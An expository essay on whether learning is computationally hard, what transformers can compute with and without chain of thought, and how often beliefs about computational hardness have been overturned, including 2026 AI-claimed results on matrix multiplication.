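But even a correct proof would imply little about instances of practical size. Xie notes that the translation raises the size of a formula to a power so large that it is best written as a tower of exponents. Suppose the power were only 1,000, so that a formula of size n became N = n<sup>1,000</sup> equations. An algorithm for unique games that took 2<sup>N<sup>1/1,000</sup></sup> steps would then solve 3-SAT in about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, which is no faster than trying every assignment. For a billion equations, N<sup>1/1,000</sup> is about 1.02.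 If P differs from NP, the proof would therefore rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for unique games, but not an algorithm that is fast on every system anyone will ever need to solve.

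## Is learning itself computationally hard?

Training a machine learning system means searching for a program that fits some examples and works on new ones. The search can fail because the examples contain too little information, or because no fast algorithm can find such a program even when they contain enough.

### Valiant's definition of efficient learning

Leslie Valiant separated these two problems in 1984. In his model, a hidden rule labels each input 0 or 1. The learner receives labeled inputs drawn at random from an unknown distribution and must output a program that predicts the labels of further inputs from the same distribution. The program may make a few mistakes, and the learner may occasionally fail because it drew unhelpful examples. This is called PAC learning because the output only has to be probably approximately correct. An algorithm learns a class of rules efficiently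 if it does this in polynomial time for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs.

A feasible number of examples is enough to determine a small circuit's behavior on most inputs. Suppose the hidden rule is a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 two-input gates. There are about 2<sup>24,200</sup> such circuits. One that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has at most a 99% chance of agreeing with a random example, so its chance of agreeing with m examples is at most 0.99<sup>m</sup>. With 1.7 million examples, these chances add up to less than 1% over all the bad circuits, so any circuit of this size that fits every example is almost certainly at least 99% accurate. But finding one by trying all 2<sup>24,200</sup> circuits is infeasible.

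If P equalled NP, we could quickly find a small circuit that fits a set of examples, if one exists. Checking whether any circuit with at most 1,000 gates fits them all is an NP problem, because the circuit is a certificate we can check by running it on each example. A fast program for NP problems would tell us whether such a circuit exists, and we could use it repeatedly to find the circuit one gate at a time, just as we could find a solution to a 3-SAT formula one variable at a time. The same method would work for circuits of any polynomial size.

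If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random functions without the key. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn every small circuit. Given a million 100-bit inputs labelled by a pseudorandom function, it would predict the labels of new inputs with 99% accuracy. If a truly random function had supplied the labels, it would be right only half the time on new inputs, because their labels would be independent coin flips. We could therefore use its accuracy to tell the two functions apart without the key, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. The argument applies to every efficient learner, including a neural network far larger than the hidden circuit.

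### Whether learning is NP-hard

If P differs from NP but one-way functions do not exist, neither argument applies, but learning would still be intractable if it were NP-hard. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets write in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (2026) that researchers suspect improper learning is NP-hard but cannot currently prove it. An improper learner may output a circuit much larger than the hidden one, whereas a proper learner must output one that is no larger.

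A similar problem, called the minimum circuit size problem, is to decide from a function's complete truth table whether a circuit with at most s gates can compute it. This problem is in NP, and it is outside P if one-way functions exist, but whether it is NP-complete has been an open question since at least the 1970s.

Goldberg and colleagues proved that improper learning is NP-hard if two conjectures are true. The first is that programmers can scramble either of two equally long programs with the same behaviour so thoroughly that nobody can tell which one they started with. Cryptographers generally expect this to be possible. The second is that for every proof system for logical formulas, there is another system with much shorter proofs of some formulas. If both conjectures are true, it is NP-hard to distinguish data that a small circuit fits perfectly from data on which even far larger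 circuits do hardly better than guessing.

In most NP-hardness proofs, a solution to the new problem can easily be turned back into a solution to the original formula. Goldberg and colleagues show that, under the same conjectures, no reduction to their learning problem can have this property. Their proof also shows that a reduction exists without constructing one.

### Ten secret bits out of 100

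Some rules are easy to learn with one method and very hard with another. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if ten secret positions contain an odd number of ones. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. Each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 60 examples almost always leave only the right one. A computer that tested a billion choices a second would need nearly five hours to test them all. With 100 secret positions among 1,000, there are about 10<sup>140</sup> choices, far too many to try.

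Looking for individual bits that are associated with the label does not reveal the secret positions. If bit 17 is 1, the label is still 1 exactly half the time, whether or not 17 is a secret position. The same is true for any combination of bits that leaves out at least one secret position, because the missing bit is equally likely to make the number of ones odd or even. Someone who has found nine of the ten positions therefore sees no sign of progress.

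In 1993 Michael Kearns defined a general type of learner that works only from averages. It can query the average of any quantity that depends on an input and its label, and each answer has a small error. If the error can be as large as 0.001, no query can rule out more than a million of the 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> choices, so the learner may need 17 million queries. Estimating each average that accurately takes about a million examples, so the total work is again about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps, no better than trying every choice.

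Gaussian elimination, the method that computes determinants quickly, finds the secret positions almost at once. The table shows a smaller case, with four bits called a, b, c and d. The unknown A is 1 if a is secret and 0 if it isn't, and B, C and D are defined the same way. We care only whether a sum is odd or even, so 1 + 1 = 0.

| a, b, c, d | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | A + B = 1 |
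| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | B + C = 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | A + B + C = 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | B + D = 0 |

Adding the equations A + B = 1 and A + B + C = 0 gives C = 1. It follows that B = 0, A = 1 and D = 0, so the secret positions are a and c. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the secret positions more than 99.9% of the time, and elimination finds them in about a million steps without using the fact that there are ten.

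The difficulty therefore comes from relying on averages, not from the problem itself. Neural networks usually rely on averages too, because each training step adjusts the weights according to their average effect on the error over a batch of examples. In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn such rules when there are only a few secret positions, and that the number of steps needed grows about as fast as the theory of averages predicts. But the limit doesn't apply to all neural networks. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that a specially designed network, trained on one example at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination.

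If some labels are wrong, elimination no longer works, and the problem becomes a version of learning with errors that uses remainders after division by two. If 10% of the labels are wrong and there are 100 bits, we can still try 100 examples at a time until all their labels are right, which happens about once in 38,000 attempts. A laptop can make that many attempts. With 1,000 bits, it would happen about once in 6 × 10<sup>45</sup> attempts. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a better algorithm in 2000, but it still takes roughly 2<sup>n/log n</sup> steps for n bits. Cryptographers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem.

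### A claimed proof that AI cannot learn to be human-like

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi and colleagues claimed to prove something much broader, that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by training it on human data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any machine learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. They argue that if the task is intractable under these ideal conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

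In the task called AI-by-Learning, Dr. Ingenia can sample pairs, each made up of a situation and a person's behaviour in it. She must find a program, no longer than a given limit K, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. The standard is very low. If there are 100 possible behaviours and five of them would be human-like in a given situation, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The program only has to beat that by a margin that shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n, where n is the size of the situation. For n = 100, a margin of 1/n<sup>2</sup> would mean a success rate of 5.01%. Her method for finding the program may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n.

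The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance. The inputs to this problem are a way to draw pairs of a bit string x and a single bit y, and a size limit k. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program no longer than k always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to decide which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara for the result that this problem is intractable.

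Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. In outline, anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each bit y as the behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
2. Run M on the pairs, with K equal to k.
3. Test the program that M produces on new pairs, and repeat the whole procedure enough times to allow for M's failures.

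If a perfect program exists, M will eventually produce one that beats chance by its required margin. If that margin is one percentage point, testing on 100,000 new pairs is enough to detect it. If no short program beats chance, nothing M produces can pass the test. A fast M would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, and hardly anyone believes such algorithms exist.

This is consistent with the statement by Goldberg and colleagues that nobody has proved learning to be NP-hard. Perfect-vs-Chance rules out only programs of the same length k, and that restriction makes hardness easier to prove. Their conjecture concerns learners that may output something far larger.

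Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys", which may look like human minds but can't capture how people think.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between van Rooij and colleagues' proof and its conclusion. They introduce AI-by-Learning with pairs that come from human behaviour, but their proof allows pairs from any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method M that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, and the reduction would then fail when it runs M on them. The proof is valid if we instead require M to work on every distribution that a fast program can sample, but the theorem is then about learning in general. Computer scientists have known since Valiant's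 work that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. It would even apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial. The mistake is like calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when every condition in that formula might have only two parts, which would make it easy to solve.

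Van Rooij points out that the distributions in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample them. But this requirement still allows behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. Human behaviour is usually more regular. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and a learner can exploit such regularities.

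Guerzhoy doubts one possible defense of the theorem, that human data must contain hard cases because people can carry out any algorithm, including one whose outputs are impossible to predict. Our working memory is small, so we usually need pen and paper to follow a complicated algorithm. The learner's task is much easier if the data include what we write down, and may be impossible for an uninteresting reason if they don't. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, but we learn nothing about human intelligence from this. The training data might also contain computer code for the algorithms that people use.

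Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij still draws the original conclusion. Discussing a later paper with Guest, Radboud University, her employer, quotes her as saying that AI companies won't get close to human-level cognition even with astronomical resources. She bases this on the 2024 theorem, but doesn't explain why learning from human behaviour should be as hard as learning from an arbitrary distribution. Without that explanation, the theorem gives no reason to think that human-like AI is intractable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to reduce a hard problem to it, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-like AI is tractable, since no one has proved that human behaviour is learnable.

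He also makes a more speculative argument in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Evolution is a physical process, and it produced people who can speak. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Anyone who cites P differing from NP as a reason to doubt that language models can reach human level may therefore be assuming too much. But evolution took billions of years and produced brains of only roughly one size. A problem can be intractable in general and still have a solution at one size, as with chess on the ordinary board.

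### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A system can also fail because it can't represent the right rule, however well it is trained. For example, a program that predicts each digit from the previous five can't add arbitrarily long numbers, because a carry may depend on digits further away. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, raise similar questions about which rules they can represent.

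A transformer breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position combines information from other positions. One pass through the layers produces one new token. Because the number of layers doesn't grow with the text, a pass resembles the shallow circuits for which researchers have proved strong limits.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the standard result, which William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023. If a network has a fixed number of layers, the text has n tokens, and each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, then shallow circuits of polynomial size can compute the result of one pass. The circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, as well as AND, OR and NOT gates. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits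 solve TC<sup>0</sup>.

Majority gates make shallow circuits much stronger because these gates can count. To compute the parity of 100 bits, 100 gates can test whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. Another layer or two can then compute whether the number of 1s is odd. The whole circuit needs about 200 gates. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), circuits in TC<sup>0</sup> can also multiply, divide and sort.

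*Ceiling of a Task* notes that if the precision of a transformer's numbers stays constant while the text grows, majority gates are unnecessary. Then the proven limit on shallow circuits applies, and a single pass can't compute parity for long enough inputs. Real models often use 16 bits per number, and a common 16-bit format can represent every whole number only up to 2,048. At the other extreme, Jorge Pérez and colleagues showed in 2021 that a transformer could carry out any computation if its numbers had unlimited digits, but no real computer can store such numbers.

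With log n bits of precision, most of the limits on what a transformer can do in one pass are conjectures. One example is working out the final order of five cups after a list of 1,000 instructions, each of which rearranges them. We can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with log n, which puts the problem in a class called NC<sup>1</sup>, and it is among the hardest problems in that class. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different, as most researchers believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through lists of every length in one pass.

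Even if the conjecture is true, this limit hardly matters in practice. If one layer could do one round, 100 layers could handle 2<sup>100</sup> instructions, far more than any text contains. The conjectured limits matter more for computations in which each step seems to need the result of the one before, such as running a program for a million steps. Nobody knows a general way to do such computations in a few rounds.

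### Thinking in steps

A language model can get around the limit imposed by its fixed number of layers by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which researchers call chain of thought. In the cup problem, it can write the new order after each instruction. Each pass then applies only one rearrangement, and after 1,000 steps the model has the answer.

This method extends to any program. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, the usual proofs show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, using the tokens it writes to track the machine's state and tape contents. With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can compute anything a Turing machine can. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a more precise result by Merrill and Sabharwal that if the number of steps is polynomial in the length of the input, transformers solve exactly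 the problems in P. So if P differs from NP, a transformer can't solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomially many steps, though it could in exponentially many.

Some newer designs also add steps by running the same layers repeatedly before producing any output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that these looped transformers can match chain of thought on any non-random computation in the same number of steps, and that they can do more when the number of steps is proportional to log n. A loop updates every position at once, so ten repetitions could combine all 1,000 cup instructions by repeatedly merging pairs, while ten written tokens could record only ten intermediate results.

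The advantage of intermediate steps is partly unproven. Nobody has shown that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, or even smaller than P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, from August 2026, still describes the larger classes only as "believed to be significantly more powerful". The claimed proof that VP differs from VNP wouldn't settle this, because it concerns algebraic circuits. If TC<sup>0</sup> equaled P, a single pass could in principle do everything that polynomially many steps can, though it might need a much larger network.

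Some limits on transformers don't depend on such conjectures. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first such limit for standard multi-layer transformers. They considered tasks that apply one lookup table after another, such as finding the manager of the owner of the tenant of a given flat. The number of attention heads (the parts that collect information from other positions), the size of each head and the precision limit how much information a position can take in at each layer. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is 65,536 bits. Chen and colleagues proved that, in one pass, a model with a fixed number of layers can't do as many lookups as it has layers unless its size grows as a power of the text's length. This limit is weaker than the conjectured one because it doesn't apply to a wide enough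 model.

The same paper finds a sign of this limit in Codex, a programming model that OpenAI described in 2021. Its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation in a chain, so five extra operations would cut it by a factor of 32 to 243. But a model with a fixed chance of error at each operation would show the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence for a limit on what one pass can compute.

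Intermediate steps can also make rules much easier to learn. A transformer can compute the parity of ten secret bits out of 100 in one pass, but training that relies on averages has difficulty finding those bits when the examples contain only the final label. The task is easier if each example also includes the running parity after one secret bit, after two, and so on. The first result equals one of the 100 bits, so at most 100 comparisons identify it. Each later result adds one secret bit to the previous parity, and finding that bit again takes at most 100 comparisons. The search shrinks from 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> choices to at most 1,000, which training that relies on averages can handle. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that neural networks can learn parity efficiently from examples with such steps. However, someone has to supply the steps, and a model that has to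 discover them from the final label alone is back to the original search.

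## How often have beliefs about hardness turned out wrong?

Most of the limits on learning and on transformers depend on unproved conjectures. Researchers have held many such beliefs since the 1950s, and have proved or disproved some of them.

### Ten beliefs and what became of them

The last two rows of the table concern claims that OpenAI published on 24 November 2026. Independent specialists have not yet confirmed them.

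| Belief | Who held it | Outcome | Year | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps | Andrei Kolmogorov | Refuted: about n<sup>1.585</sup> steps are enough | 1960 | Too pessimistic |
| Linear programming has no polynomial-time algorithm | Some researchers, after the standard method failed on artificial cases | Refuted by Leonid Khachiyan | 1979 | Too pessimistic |
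| A program that can remember only a few states can't find the majority of n bits in polynomial time | Allan Borodin and colleagues | Refuted by David Barrington: five states are enough | 1986 | Too pessimistic |
| With very little memory, some yes-answers are easier to confirm than the matching no-answers | Most complexity theorists | Refuted by Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi | 1987 | Too pessimistic |
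| Questioning a powerful but untrusted machine lets a weak checker go only slightly beyond NP | Most complexity theorists | Refuted: the checker can handle all of PSPACE | 1990 | Too pessimistic |
| Testing whether a number is prime takes only polynomial time | Most number theorists | Proved | 2002 | None |
| Deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels is easier than NP-complete problems | Most complexity theorists | Supported: László Babai found an algorithm that is almost polynomial | 2015 | None so far |
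| A program that runs for t steps can need about t/log t cells of memory | Many complexity theorists | Refuted by Ryan Williams: about √(t log t) cells are enough | 2025 | Too pessimistic |
| The Fourier transform of n samples takes about n log n steps | Most researchers | Claimed refutation: about n√log n | 2026 | Too pessimistic, if the claim stands |
| Multiplying n × n matrices takes little more than n<sup>2</sup> steps | Many researchers | Claimed refutation: about n<sup>2.25</sup> | 2026 | Too optimistic, if the claim stands |

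If both claims stand, eight of the ten beliefs were wrong, but 80% is not a reliable overall error rate, because textbooks retell the surprises and seldom mention conjectures that turned out as expected. The cases also differ in kind, since some results refuted a stated conjecture, others proved one, and Williams answered a question that few people were still asking.

### Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication

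In the autumn of 1960 Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, told a seminar in Moscow that he thought multiplying two n-digit numbers needs about n<sup>2</sup> steps, as the school method does. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, found a faster method within a week. He later guessed that Kolmogorov had believed this because people had multiplied the school way for thousands of years and would have found a faster method if one existed.

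To multiply 47 by 63, the school method uses four products of single digits. Karatsuba's method uses three:

1. 4 × 6 = 24, which is the number of hundreds.
2. 7 × 3 = 21, which is the number of units.
3. (4 + 7) × (6 + 3) = 99. Subtracting 24 and 21 leaves 54, which is the number of tens.

The total is 2,400 + 540 + 21 = 2,961. For longer numbers, we can split each number in half, then split the halves, and so on down to single digits. Each doubling of the length then triples the number of products instead of quadrupling it. Ignoring carries, multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes about 59,000 single-digit products instead of more than a million.

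The thousands of years without a faster method were weak evidence because hardly anyone had looked for one, whereas many people have searched for a fast 3-SAT algorithm.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps, because each of the n<sup>2</sup> entries in the answer is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent to about 2.81. Computational Complexity's *Matrix Mult (you heard it here... third?)* (2011) calls his result "a cautionary tale" and notes that it also showed Gaussian elimination is not optimal.

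Later researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), François Le Gall of Nagoya University described the gains since 1987 as small and extremely difficult to obtain. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n<sup>2</sup> entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, though they had little evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions were based on a sense of how the world should be. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2, although he knew of no strong argument for or against it.

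On 6 October 2026 OpenAI claimed matrix multiplication algorithms with exponents as close as we like to 2.25, and on 24 November it claimed a proof that no algorithm can have a lower exponent. If all constants are 1, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows would take about three billion steps with the 2024 exponent and one billion with an exponent of 2.25. An exponent of 2 would reduce that to 100 million, but the November proof, if correct, rules that out for large matrices. Aaronson found the proof more surprising than the number, because he had never expected proving that the exponent must be above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

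The paper also gives a bound for each matrix size. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n<sup>2.25</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For 4 × 4 matrices, the bound is only 12. The best method for this size mentioned in Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* uses 48, so at small sizes the true minimum could be far above the bound.

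The proof concerns a different problem, checking whether a list contains any repeated items. According to OpenAI's model, an exponent below 2.25 would let us merge many networks that check separate lists into one much smaller network. Repeating the merger would shrink the network below the minimum size established in another part of the paper.

By 26 November no outside mathematician had published an assessment of the proof, though three proof checkers had accepted a Lean version. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* reports that this version covers only algorithms without division, but Kasanmascheff writes that it also covers algorithms with division. The difference hardly matters for real or complex numbers, because Strassen proved in 1973 that using division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications in those cases.

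In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun published a preprint arguing that the exponent is 2 after all. This contradicts OpenAI's result, which has passed a machine check, so Sun's seems more likely to contain the mistake.

Nobody uses the record-breaking matrix multiplication algorithms found since 1987, because their constant factors are too large. A better exponent doesn't by itself make those factors smaller, though Root.cz suggests that faster matrix multiplication could greatly affect the training of AI systems.

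### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples, such as points in a sound recording, and measures the strength of each of n frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n steps. OpenAI's October release contained a very slight improvement, which replaced log n with log n raised to an exponent just below 1. On 24 November the company claimed to have brought that exponent as close as we like to one-half, and to have proved that it can't go lower. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

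These figures count the gates in a linear circuit, where each gate multiplies two values by chosen weights and adds the results. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that if the weights can't exceed a fixed size, the transform needs about n log n gates. His proof shows that each gate can increase the largest determinant formed from the circuit's values by at most a fixed factor, so it takes many gates to reach the transform's own determinant, which has size n<sup>n/2</sup>.

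OpenAI's claim is compatible with this theorem only if its circuits use weights that grow with n. Large weights tend to magnify rounding errors, so the new circuits may be of little use on real hardware. The belief in n log n was correct for circuits with small weights, but researchers had extended it to all linear circuits without a proof. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI has formalised both the circuit and the limit in Lean.

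### Conjectures that turned out to be true

Specialists had expected several of that autumn's other results. Few had doubted, for example, that VP differs from VNP. Aaronson also lists a claimed proof that L equals BPL among OpenAI's October results. Most complexity theorists already believed this equality, which means roughly that programs with very little memory gain no important ability from random choices.

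The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had a longer history of failed attempts at a proof. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it in 2009, and Aaronson blogged in 2019 about a proof that turned out to be wrong. The conjecture is that if a polynomial takes values between 0 and 1 whenever its variables are zeros and ones, and those values vary substantially, then at least one variable has a noticeable effect on the value. The minimum effect would depend on the polynomial's degree but not on the number of variables.

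An AI system reportedly proved the conjecture in November 2026. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the result excludes a type of quantum speedup that most researchers hadn't believed in. Aaronson also corrected people on Twitter who thought the proof would change how engineers build quantum computers. Confirmations like this are easily forgotten because they seldom give anyone a reason to change their plans.

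### Williams's result about memory

A program that runs for t steps can use at most about t cells of memory, because writing to a cell takes a step. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that any such program can be rewritten to use about t/log t cells, though the new version may take far longer. Others soon showed that this method couldn't do better, and nobody improved the bound for 50 years. In 2025 Williams proved that about √(t log t) cells are enough. If all constants are set to 1, a run of a trillion steps needs about six million cells instead of 25 billion.

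Williams cuts the run into blocks of steps. Each block depends only on the few earlier blocks that last wrote to the parts of memory it reads. Those blocks depend on others in turn, so the dependencies form a tree with the final answer at the top. The obvious way to compute the answer keeps one intermediate result for each level of the tree, which saves no memory.

He avoided this with a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz, which puts new values into cells that are already in use. Suppose two cells hold 5 and 7, which we will need later, and we want to add the product of 2 and 3 to a third cell. We can add 2 to the first cell or 3 to the second, and subtract them again later, but we have nowhere to store 2 and 3 separately. We can change the third cell in four stages:

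1. With 2 added to the first cell and 3 to the second, add their product, 7 × 10 = 70.
2. With only the first cell changed, subtract 7 × 7 = 49.
3. With only the second cell changed, subtract 5 × 10 = 50.
4. With both cells restored, add 5 × 7 = 35.

The third cell has gone up by 70 − 49 − 50 + 35 = 6, which is 2 × 3, and the other two hold 5 and 7 again. Cook and Mertz extended this trick to whole trees. James Cook's father, Stephen Cook, who proved that 3-SAT is NP-complete, had helped design the tree problem as one that should need much more memory.

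Williams's theorem also gives a new lower bound. Diagonalisation shows that programs with more memory can solve more problems. Since a run of t steps needs only about √t memory, some problems solvable with n cells of memory need nearly n<sup>2</sup> steps. To prove that PSPACE is larger than P, someone would have to replace the square root with arbitrarily small powers of t.

Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the argument about repeated items in OpenAI's matrix paper unexpectedly includes a lower bound for Boolean circuits of unrestricted depth, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The circuits need at least n(log n)<sup>a</sup> gates for some a above zero. For large enough n, that exceeds every fixed multiple of n, including the previous record of about 3.1n.

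Researchers had wanted such a bound since the early 1970s, but OpenAI hadn't mentioned proving one. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed before publication. A separate preprint of 4 December also states a bound of this type. Neither proof has been peer reviewed.

### The October 2026 release as a sample

To measure how often beliefs about hardness are wrong, we would need a list of beliefs chosen without knowing the outcomes. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 comes closest. According to Aaronson, the company tried a model on about 4,000 open problems from many areas of mathematics, spending about three hours of heavy computation on each, and reported 372 results, a success rate of about 9%. The figure of 4,000 is second-hand, and Aaronson had first written 8,000.

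Even this calculation isn't possible for OpenAI's previous batch of ten results in August. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, but Brown didn't say how many.

Three famous conjectures were missing from the October release:

- P ≠ NP.
- P = BPP, which means that any problem a fast program can solve with random choices also has a fast program that makes none.
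- NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which means that some problem in NEXP has no circuits of polynomial size.

Aaronson was sure that OpenAI had tried these three problems, and concluded that the greatest open problems are "indeed pretty hard". But if the model had the same 9% chance of solving every problem, it would miss all three about 75% of the time. Their absence from the release is therefore weak evidence that they are unusually difficult to prove, and almost no evidence about whether they are true. Their absence may also be temporary. The release also lacked a lower bound for matrix multiplication, and OpenAI published one seven weeks later. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model had been working on it since October.

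Some of the results will not hold up. OpenAI retracted a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, because of a sign error. Huxiu reported withdrawals and corrections that affected 17 of the 722 papers, or about 2%. The true share of flawed papers is probably higher, because most of the papers had had few readers and some had no Lean proof. Mediafax notes that OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw results, some of which may have problems. Human proofs can also contain errors. Harald Helfgott found a mistake in Babai's proof about a year after its publication, and Babai repaired it within days.

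The sample has other faults. OpenAI chose the problems, and Aaronson's figures don't separate conjectures that the model proved from those it refuted. The release also contained no cryptography, an absence he called extremely conspicuous. His sources told him that AI companies had begun to test important ciphers discreetly, so any successes may be missing from the public record.

### Why most known errors were too pessimistic

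Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness has a fairer list, of 12 problems that nobody had shown to be either in P or NP-complete. By 2025 researchers had settled ten of them. Five are in P, including linear programming and testing for primes, and five are NP-hard. The book also listed more than 300 problems as NP-complete, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. But such an algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all the others, so these are not 300 independent pieces of evidence that the problems are hard.

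Eight of the ten beliefs in the table were wrong, and seven of those were too pessimistic. This is partly because excessive pessimism is easier to discover. A single algorithm can refute a belief that is too pessimistic, but refuting one that is too optimistic requires a lower bound, and researchers have proved few strong ones. Even if they had erred equally often in both directions, most of the known errors would be pessimistic. If AI systems really can now prove such bounds, more beliefs may turn out to have been too optimistic.

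Most refuted beliefs about running time concerned an exponent or a smaller factor, not the line between polynomial and exponential time. Karatsuba lowered an exponent from 2 to 1.585, and the new algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths lowered theirs by less than a thousandth. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, and they credited the main ideas to an AI model. Aaronson explains that their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network, whereas the best earlier algorithm that made no random choices took longer by a factor called α(n). That factor is at most four for any network that could ever exist.

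Linear programming was suspected to be intractable before it was shown to be in P, but its yes-answers and no-answers were both known to have short certificates, which was a clue that it might be easier. The same was true of testing for primes. If any NP-complete problem had short certificates for both answers, every problem in NP would too, which most researchers doubt. So linear programming and primality testing are poor precedents for a fast 3-SAT algorithm.

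The refuted belief about confirming no-answers with little memory is a more worrying precedent for P ≠ NP. Like P ≠ NP, it held that two classes are different, and most specialists accepted it because nobody could see how they might be equal. The question had been open since 1964, and the proof that they are equal takes about a page. To confirm that no path through a network leads to a certain point, it is enough to know exactly how many points can be reached and then find paths to that number of other points, one at a time. Immerman and Szelepcsényi found a way to compute the number with very little memory.

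## How much weight should possibilities nobody has thought of get?

P either equals NP or it doesn't, and no future event will change which, so it is awkward to say that they differ with a probability of 97%. The standard rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. If the axioms of mathematics imply that P differs from NP, then by these rules anyone who accepts the axioms should already be certain of it.

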